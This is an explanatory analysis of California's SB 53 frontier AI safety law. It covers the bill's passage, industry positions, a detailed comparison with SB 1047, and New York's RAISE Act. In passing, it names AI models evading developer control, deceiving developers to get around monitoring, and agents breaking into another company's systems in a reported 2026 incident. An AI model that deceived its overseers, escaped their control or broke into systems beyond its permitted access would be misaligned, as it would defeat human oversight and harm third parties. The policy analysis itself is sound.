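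But Lehane's proposal would have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI, his company. He wanted California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He wrote in the same letter that OpenAI had just announced that it intended to sign the EU code. The company had also committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for capabilities that affect national security. Under his proposal, OpenAI would probably have counted as compliant with SB 53 before the law took effect.

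A developer would have needed to sign only the EU code or a federal testing agreement, not both. As Lehane pointed out, the EU code contains requirements similar to many of California's. A federal testing agreement is a much poorer substitute, because it need not require a company to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Lehane also asked the state to recognise the signature, but did not propose that anyone in California check whether the company kept its promises.

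His better argument was that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need secret information and national security expertise. This is true, but SB 53 did not require California to test anything. In a summary published the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that state rules should not impose requirements designed for large companies on small developers, but the July amendments had already exempted them.

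Wiener's final text included a much narrower version of the idea. It let Cal OES accept compliance with a federal rule in place of California's incident reporting if the federal rule was at least as strict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list such a provision in its summary of the 8 July text, so the timing is consistent with OpenAI's letter having prompted the provision, but does not show that it did.

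After Newsom signed the bill, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. Nathan Calvin, by then the general counsel of Encode, responded in October by publicly accusing OpenAI of intimidation. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes his accusation in detail. In August, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy had served Calvin with a subpoena at dinner time. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, demanding all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

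Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask who funded Encode, but it is less clear how Calvin's messages about a state bill were relevant to a lawsuit over OpenAI's non-profit mission. Encode answered that Musk did not fund it and refused to hand over any documents. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

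### Why Anthropic endorsed the bill

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given technical assistance with the bill.

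In its letter of support, which the Assembly committee printed, Anthropic said it would still prefer a federal law, but AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also pointed out that it already did most of what the bill required. It published a policy on how it evaluates and reduces risks, and released long documents on each model's abilities and limits. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, but nothing required any of them to continue.

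Anthropic's main argument for making these practices compulsory was about competition. Careful testing takes time, and publishing bad results can drive customers away, so a developer that does both may fall behind one that does neither. When companies are competing closely, each has a reason to do less of both. A law that binds all of them removes some of this pressure. Such a law also suits Anthropic commercially, since it would require little change from a company that already complied and could require more from a less open rival. This is a reason to read the endorsement with some care, but the argument about competition could still be correct.

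SB 53 deals with only part of the problem, however, because a company that wants to spend less on safety can still publish a less demanding framework. Anthropic had warned of this in 2024, but in its 2025 letter it conceded only that no major law is perfect.

### What the trade bodies still objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter on the September text. They thanked Wiener for the recent amendments but objected to who had to comply, what information the state would hold and how it would punish mistakes. They did not object to safety frameworks as such.

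They wanted the bill to apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and quoted the working group's warning about companies like DeepSeek. They overlooked the lighter duties that the September text placed on smaller frontier developers, including incident reports. They also wanted the bill to say that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. This was a reasonable request for clarity, since the committee's summary of the bill contains no such rule.

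Their concern about secrecy was stronger. Every three months, large developers would have to send Cal OES a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they used in-house. A stolen summary could help an attacker. The bill required Cal OES to restrict access and let developers propose a different reasonable schedule, but the trade bodies wanted firmer safeguards. They also asked that developers be allowed to redact confidential information without explanation. This would have made it hard for readers to tell whether a company was protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing test result.

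The three trade groups argued that existing whistleblower law was enough and that AI did not need special rules. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a section of the Labor Code on unsafe working conditions. But Sarbanes-Oxley is mainly about fraud, and a model that could help someone make a weapon does not necessarily make the developer's office unsafe. The governor's working group had identified this gap. The trade groups replied, in effect, that the limits of existing law were useful because employees and companies could both tell when it applied, whereas people in a research laboratory may disagree about what counts as a substantial danger.

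They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, twice as long as the correction period Wiener had dropped in September. They called the 15-day deadline for incident reports inflexible because a company might not know all the facts by then. This objection was less convincing because the bill allowed a developer to file an amended report later.

### Why the opposition was weaker

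Removing liability probably did the most to calm the industry. In 2024, opponents had objected at length to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The 2025 joint letter contains complaints about fines but nothing about that kind of liability. TechCrunch's *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed*, a summary of an interview with Adam Billen of Encode, describes the approach as "transparency without liability".

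The dates support this explanation too. In its July analysis, the Assembly committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups as opposed unless amended. The 8 July text already lacked SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement and audits, but it had no revenue threshold. By September, Wiener had set the threshold at $500 million and cut the maximum fine, but these groups had not changed their positions. Most of the difference from 2024 therefore existed before those concessions.

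The importance of the audits is harder to judge. The committee listed their removal among the concessions to opponents, so somebody presumably objected to them, but the committee did not say who. OpenAI, Google or Meta might have openly opposed SB 53 if it had still included audits, but no public statement from them settles this.

The revenue threshold should have mattered most to start-ups. San Francisco Public Press counts only five Bay Area companies that SB 53 would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Local News Matters reports that more than 130 founders had signed a letter with Y Combinator against SB 1047, and nothing comparable appears in the 2025 committee list. But the founders had opposed SB 1047 even though its $100 million minimum training cost spared almost all of them, so an exemption alone was not enough to win them over. The July positions also suggest that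 a revenue threshold was not essential.

The largest firms could comply with SB 53 easily because of their existing voluntary practices. Anthropic said so directly, and Lehane acknowledged that the EU code already imposed similar requirements. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener pointed to voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of these companies also had safety protocols in 2024 but still resisted SB 1047. Their existing practices reduced the opposition in 2025 because SB 53 required little beyond them.

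The expert report seems to have influenced Newsom more than the companies. He had commissioned it, and vetoing a bill based on its advice would have been awkward to explain. It also gave everyone a shared standard. Anthropic cited it in favour of SB 53, and the trade bodies quoted it against particular clauses, which is milder than rejecting regulation altogether. Wiener had also changed his approach. In July he wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to ask for their views, according to Project Liberty, and Mebust said he held discussions with TechNet.

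Newsom and Anthropic both cited inaction in Congress as a reason for a state law. That explains less than they suggest, because Congress was just as inactive in 2024, when Wiener made the same argument and lost. The difference in 2025 was that the Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted to pause state AI laws, as Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) notes.

Bloomberg Government reported in August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech* cites a New York Times report that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had also pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. A company that hopes Congress will override state laws has less reason to fight a mild one. This is an inference from the companies'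 spending and lobbying, but it would explain why they could leave SB 53 alone without accepting that states should regulate them.

### The signing message and the criticism

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law would help California monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, and that it built on the expert report. He offered the law as a blueprint for other governments while the country had no comprehensive federal framework.

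Newsom wrote more about the federal government than he had in his veto message. He said that if it adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, California should align its rules with them so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the Legislature to watch for such standards. Lehane had asked for something similar, but Newsom made alignment depend on the strength of the federal standards, so a company's signature on a voluntary agreement would not have been enough.

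The governor did not repeat his main objection to SB 1047, that it overlooked dangerous smaller models, though this applied to SB 53 as well. This time, his office had helped draft the bill. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked the administration for working with him to refine it. In 2024, he had complained that the administration raised its objections too late.

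Critics thought SB 53 had conceded too much for this cooperation. KQED made the point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The most detailed criticism, in San Francisco Public Press, focused on the lower fines, the narrower duty to report hacking, and the companies' right to redact their published plans without showing the state what they had removed. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 53, told the newspaper that the authorities should treat the theft of a model's weights as a warning sign, because it makes the whole model insecure and can lead to injuries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. They seem right, and the narrow reporting duty is probably the most serious of the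 three weaknesses.

SB 53's fine of up to $1 million punishes a company for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or to follow its own framework. Victims could still seek compensation through an ordinary negligence claim. The newspaper's figure of $20,000 per life, which divides the maximum fine by 50 deaths, is therefore misleading.

The Assembly committee indicated that Wiener weakened the bill to satisfy opponents, which is strong evidence that he did. It is much less clear who asked for which change. Mebust said that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain individual edits.

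Wiener defended the result at the hearing on 11 September. When the Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked how the state could be sure that the bill would not stifle innovation, he answered that safety and innovation support each other, because a serious accident would provoke a far harsher public reaction. He called the bill "very light touch". This was a good answer to Dixon's concern, but it did not address the complaint that the bill was too weak. Woodside came closer to doing so when he told San Francisco Public Press that nobody yet knows what all the harms from AI will be, and that disclosure would give legislators the evidence they need to write more targeted rules later.

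## SB 53 as enacted, compared with SB 1047

The final text of SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) is 16 pages long, ten pages shorter than SB 1047. It applies to any company that trains a large enough model, but most of its duties apply only to those with large revenues.

### Who the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that have trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations or have started a training run that they intend to take past that figure.

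SB 1047 did not specify which computing counted towards its threshold. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the law would apply. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition refers to computing the developer itself used. SB 53 omits SB 1047's separate threshold for such companies.

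A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a big technology company is therefore a large frontier developer. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing does not qualify as large unless its affiliates have enough revenue.

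Outsiders can find it hard to tell which companies SB 53 covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. San Francisco Public Press, however, describes Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and SB 53 does not require them to publish it. Someone who finds no safety framework on a company's website may not know whether the company is breaking the law or is not covered by it. SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to send the Attorney General a signed statement, which would have given the state a list of them.

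### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in SB 53 refer to catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
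- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a larger piece of software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so an attack that cost a company $300 million in repairs and $2 billion in share value would count as $300 million in damage.

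SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than SB 1047's definition of critical harm in most respects. The damage threshold is twice as high, and there is no catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. SB 1047 also covered attacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave a person precise instructions. Under SB 53, if a criminal used a model as an adviser and approved every step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would fall outside the definition, regardless of the damage. LawAI thinks the same is true of any attack that a human directs. That may go slightly too far, since someone could give an AI agent a target and then leave it to work unsupervised.

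SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more precisely than SB 1047 defined its harms. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, while SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, which is easier for developers to plan around. But the single-incident rule produces odd results. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. The law might not treat this as a catastrophic risk if no single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

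### The frontier AI framework

Each large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
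- applying safeguards on the basis of those tests
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
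- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

The list in SB 53 covers much of what SB 1047 required in a safety and security protocol, but SB 1047 also set a standard for the contents. The protocol had to contain protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and state them specifically enough for an outsider to check. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer could set its threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons far higher than its competitors do, and the Attorney General would have no express ground to object to it.

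The framework becomes binding once the developer adopts it. If a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and then skips the test for one model, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless, and the Attorney General can seek a fine.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year but can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model under the revised framework the next day, and wait nearly a month to publish its justification. The transparency report that accompanies the release might reveal the change sooner.

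### Transparency reports, in-house use and false statements

A developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it releases the model to others. Publishing the model's weights counts as a release, but giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not.

A smaller frontier developer's report can be very short and doesn't have to address whether the model is dangerous. It needs only the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

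A large frontier developer must also include in its report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put everything in the system card it would probably have published anyway. SB 1047 would have required records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, which a summary usually won't allow. The report may also appear on the day the model is released, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to examine it beforehand.

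A company may use a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it, or never release it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing. The public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law, and Cal OES may show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

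Because of the word "any", a developer that carried out no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to summarise. Its framework must still describe how it manages risk from in-house use. SB 1047 would have required the developer to test the model and put safeguards in place before using it in-house.

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers informal statements as well as official documents. If an executive told a journalist that a model could not help with a biological weapon, knowing that the company's own tests had found otherwise, the company would be in violation.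 SB 1047's ban covered only statements about the safety protocol that already violated another state law.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047, as passed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted protocol and audit report on request. SB 53 doesn't give the Attorney General that right, so the state might have to investigate or sue to find out whether a redaction was justified.

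### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, whatever its revenue. The law recognises four kinds:

- **Theft or tampering that hurts someone.** An unauthorised person gets into, changes or copies a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **A catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- **Loss of control that hurts someone.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
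- **Dangerous deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before any harm occurs. If foreign spies copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. Under SB 1047, it would have had to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to report a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

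SB 53 usually requires a developer to report a safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours, and that period could begin as soon as the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. SB 53 does not contain that wording, so a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text does not make clear whether the developer must also file the ordinary report with Cal OES. A bigger problem, LawAI points out, is that the event must first qualify as a critical safety incident. Except in cases of deception, someone will usually have been hurt, and further harm will be imminent, before the 24 hours begin.

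An incident report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved in-house use of a frontier model, and the developer may amend it later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES has to review only the reports from developers. From 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names. Cal OES and the Attorney General may also share individual reports with the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not give Cal OES the power to make a company change anything.

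### Whistleblowers

Before SB 53, California's general whistleblower law protected employees in every industry who reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of the law. SB 53 created new legal duties, so that law now covers reports of more kinds of violations. Any employee of a developer, including a receptionist, is now protected when telling the authorities that the company has ignored its own framework or lied about it. LawAI considers this the biggest success of the whistleblower rules.

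The new protection for reporting dangers that break no law covers far fewer people. It applies only to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

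Nobody can be sure yet how many employees the act's whistleblower protections cover. A member of a team that tests whether models can help with weapons is clearly covered. A security engineer may be too, because the whistleblower part of the act has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights if it results in damage to property. LawAI thinks the protections could cover a substantial share of a laboratory's staff or only a few members of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

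Amendments to SB 53 in early September 2025 removed whistleblower protections for contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. An official analysis for the California Legislature described the 2 September version as protecting contractors, but the 5 September version did not. This is a serious omission because AI companies often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. If a contractor finds that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen and reports this to the Attorney General, SB 53 does not stop the company from ending her contract.

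Some contractors may be able to argue that they are legally employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm note, advises developers to review their contracts with outside firms because California defines employment broadly. But a contractor deciding whether to risk her income by speaking up would want more certainty about her legal protection.

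Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording to San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly, and that companies had real concerns about their trade secrets. Those concerns are a better reason to limit who may receive a report than to exclude contractors, who would have been reporting to the Attorney General or the company, not to the press. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, car makers and railways protect contractors as well as employees who report safety hazards.

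The newspaper overstated another limit, however. SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic *risk*, so they do not have to wait for a disaster. The newspaper reported that the law does not protect employees before harm occurs unless they predict a catastrophe or report a violation of the law, and its comparison table lists them simply as "not protected". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* similarly argues that harm should not have to reach such dramatic levels before an employee can report it. Both articles rely heavily on the definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Wiener was broadly right when he told the newspaper that the protection applied "before or after" harm.

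The main difficulty is the size of the risk the rule requires. A tester who expects a model to contribute to 20 deaths has no protection under this rule unless the company has also broken the law. Reasonable cause is a fairly generous standard, so she does not have to prove that more than 50 people would die or be seriously hurt, but she still has to estimate a number that nobody can calculate well. SB 1047 had a similar problem with "mass casualties", though its list of comparable harms gave employees more grounds for reporting.

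Covered employees can report dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Cal OES is not on this list. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to those who use it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. SB 53 does not expressly prohibit a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

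An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters more than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000, a trivial amount for a company with $500 million in revenue.

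### Enforcement, federal rules and the yearly review

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A violation can be a missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework. The law does not specify how to count violations, so if a company ignored its framework for six months, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or many.

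This penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have a legal duty to report incidents and tell the truth about their risks, but SB 53 provides no fine for violating either duty. The Attorney General might try another statute, such as California's general law against unlawful business practices. Outside its whistleblower rules, SB 53 does not mention damages or injunctions against developers, though it leaves people's rights under other laws intact.

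Money may be a further limit. According to the Senate's final floor analysis, the Attorney General's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, a cost it said it could not absorb. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final text assigns to Cal OES, so the department may need somewhat less.

Federal rules can replace only SB 53's incident-reporting requirements. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding in California. But the federal standard does not have to require a report to California, so the state could learn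 less about incidents than before. The requirements for a framework and transparency reports and the ban on false statements would still apply.

The act also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it overrides any adopted since the start of 2025. San Francisco, for example, could not require the audits that the Legislature removed.

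The Department of Technology's yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department has to consider federal and international thresholds, whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. The review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The Legislature can amend those at any time, but no agency has to report to it each year on whether they work.

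CalCompute, the plan for a public computing cluster, is nearly unchanged from SB 1047 and still depends on the Legislature for funding. The consortium that designs it must report by 1 January 2027. The Government Operations Agency expected the planning alone to cost $2.5 million.

### The two bills side by side

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Fate of the SB 1047 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: computing | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Kept |
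| Scope: money | Training compute worth more than $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Dropped; revenue test new |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | None | Dropped |
| Safety document | Protocol that must meet the duty of care | Framework with safeguards of the developer's choice | Weakened |
| Public report on each model | None | Transparency report at release | New |
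| In-house use | Tests and safeguards beforehand | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | Weakened |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | None | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developer discloses its use of outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | 15 days, mostly for events that have hurt someone; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
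| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and officers | All employees for violations; covered employees for dangers | Weakened |
| Regulator | Government Operations Agency writes rules; Board of Frontier Models approves them | No rule-maker for safety; Cal OES receives reports | Dropped |
| Penalties | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm | Weakened, but easier to trigger |
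| Private computing clusters | Operators check their customers and can shut them down | None | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute | CalCompute | Kept |
| Federal rules | Developers consider federal guidance | Can replace state incident reporting | New |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another law firm's note, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. This is true of nearly every row, but not of penalties for violations that endanger nobody, because SB 1047 had no large fine against developers for those violations.

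### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two companies each spend a few dollars more than $100 million on computing to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. One has $600 million in yearly revenue, the other has $200 million, and neither has affiliates. SB 1047 applied only if the computing cost exceeded $100 million. This example leaves out the bill's adjustment for inflation.

| | Company with $600 million in revenue | Company with $200 million in revenue |
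|---|---|---|
| Duties under SB 1047 | Reasonable care, safety protocol, shutdown capability, tests, safeguards, yearly audit, signed statements, 72-hour incident reports, whistleblower rules | The same |
| Maximum penalty under SB 1047 | $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, if there is harm or imminent danger | The same |
| Duties under SB 53 | Framework, full transparency report, summaries on in-house use, incident reports, no false statements about risk or the framework, whistleblower rules with an anonymous channel | Short transparency report, incident reports, no false statements about risk, whistleblower rules without the channel |
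| Maximum penalty under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None |

SB 1047 did not distinguish between the companies because its criteria concerned only the model. A first fine under SB 1047 could have equaled 5% of the smaller company's annual revenue. Under SB 53, the larger company's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.17% of its revenue. The table leaves out damages, which the Attorney General could also have sought under SB 1047, and the separate penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers.

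If each company published its safety document two months late and nobody was in danger, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for an injunction but not the percentage fine. Under SB 53, the larger company could owe up to $1 million, though a court would probably set a much lower figure. SB 53 doesn't require the smaller company to write the document.

If both companies skipped important safety tests and an attacker then used their models to kill 60 people, SB 1047 would have allowed the state to seek up to $10 million from each for a first violation, plus damages. Under SB 53, the larger company would face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its framework if it had promised those tests there. The smaller one would face no SB 53 fine, even if it also hid the incident from Cal OES. Victims could still sue either company for negligence.

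The two models could be equally dangerous, so the difference in how the law treats their developers has to rest on what each company can afford. That is a reasonable basis for exempting a start-up from paperwork, but a poor reason to exempt a company from every fine when it can spend $100 million on a single training run. If the smaller company's revenue rose above $500 million, it would become a large frontier developer at the start of the following year.

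### Promises that companies write themselves

Critics say that SB 53 only requires companies to keep promises they choose to make. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* calls the result "disclosure of intentions". It scores the law against ten principles and finds partial alignment with three, vague alignment with five and no alignment with two. Some of these scores are harsh. For example, the analysis marks SB 53 down for having no rules on the origin of training data, but data origin has little to do with catastrophic risk, and another California law already requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their data. The low score for accountability is better founded, because SB 53 does not require independent checks on whether developers keep their promises.

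The law may also reward vague promises. Suppose one developer commits to two weeks of testing by outside biologists, and another promises only "appropriate evaluation". If both stop testing after three days, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can probably defend itself. Company lawyers will notice this when they revise their frameworks. Under SB 1047, the second developer would have gained less from its vagueness, because a court could have compared its protocol with those of developers of similar models and found a lack of reasonable care.

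Supporters reply that SB 53 turned voluntary promises into enforceable ones. Before 2026, a developer could abandon its safety policy without telling anyone, and no California law dealt specifically with such a breach. Brookings calls SB 53 the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. A large developer must now follow its published policy or risk a fine, and must explain any material change to it. The law also protects employees who report a breach, which partly makes up for the lack of audits.

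SB 53's ban on false statements and its duty to report incidents apply regardless of what a company's framework contains. An empty framework would probably be illegal too, since the act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Every large developer has to address the same ten matters, so journalists and researchers can compare the answers and criticise the weak ones.

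Others defend the modest scope itself. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Singer had also worked on the governor's expert report. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the law leaves room for experiments while giving the state the data it needs to deal with risks as they emerge. The claim about data is too generous, because the state does not hear about most near misses.

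Supporters are right that developers now face legal consequences for breaching their own commitments, a real gain with companies that had already made detailed ones, but the law sets hardly any minimum for a company that would rather promise little, as critics point out. The Legislature wrote in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty under the act. After an accident, an injured person could still bring a negligence claim and use the developer's framework as evidence of the precautions it had thought necessary. That would help people injured by a company with a good framework, but it also gives cautious companies another reason to keep future frameworks vague.

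## Other states and the federal challenge, 2025 to 2026

New York, Illinois and Utah took up frontier AI bills after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York passed a bill much like the vetoed one and then rewrote it to match SB 53. Illinois enacted the yearly audit requirement that California had dropped. Utah's bill, which resembled SB 53, failed after the White House objected. The Trump administration and some members of Congress were also trying to displace state AI laws altogether.

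### New York's RAISE Act

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, a few weeks before Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and much of its wording resembles SB 1047's. It required large developers to write a safety and security protocol and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. SB 1047 would have allowed the same fines for a model that cost $100 million to train.

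An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, also required a yearly independent audit and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, lists both among the provisions that New York dropped in 2026. But legislators probably removed them before the June vote, and so before the governor began to negotiate, since the summary of the enacted law in AGORA's database entry, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, mentions neither.

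City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened those negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a text nearly identical to SB 53. Legislators first refused it but eventually won some changes to her text. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to the bill to pressure from the technology industry, which the sponsors resisted.

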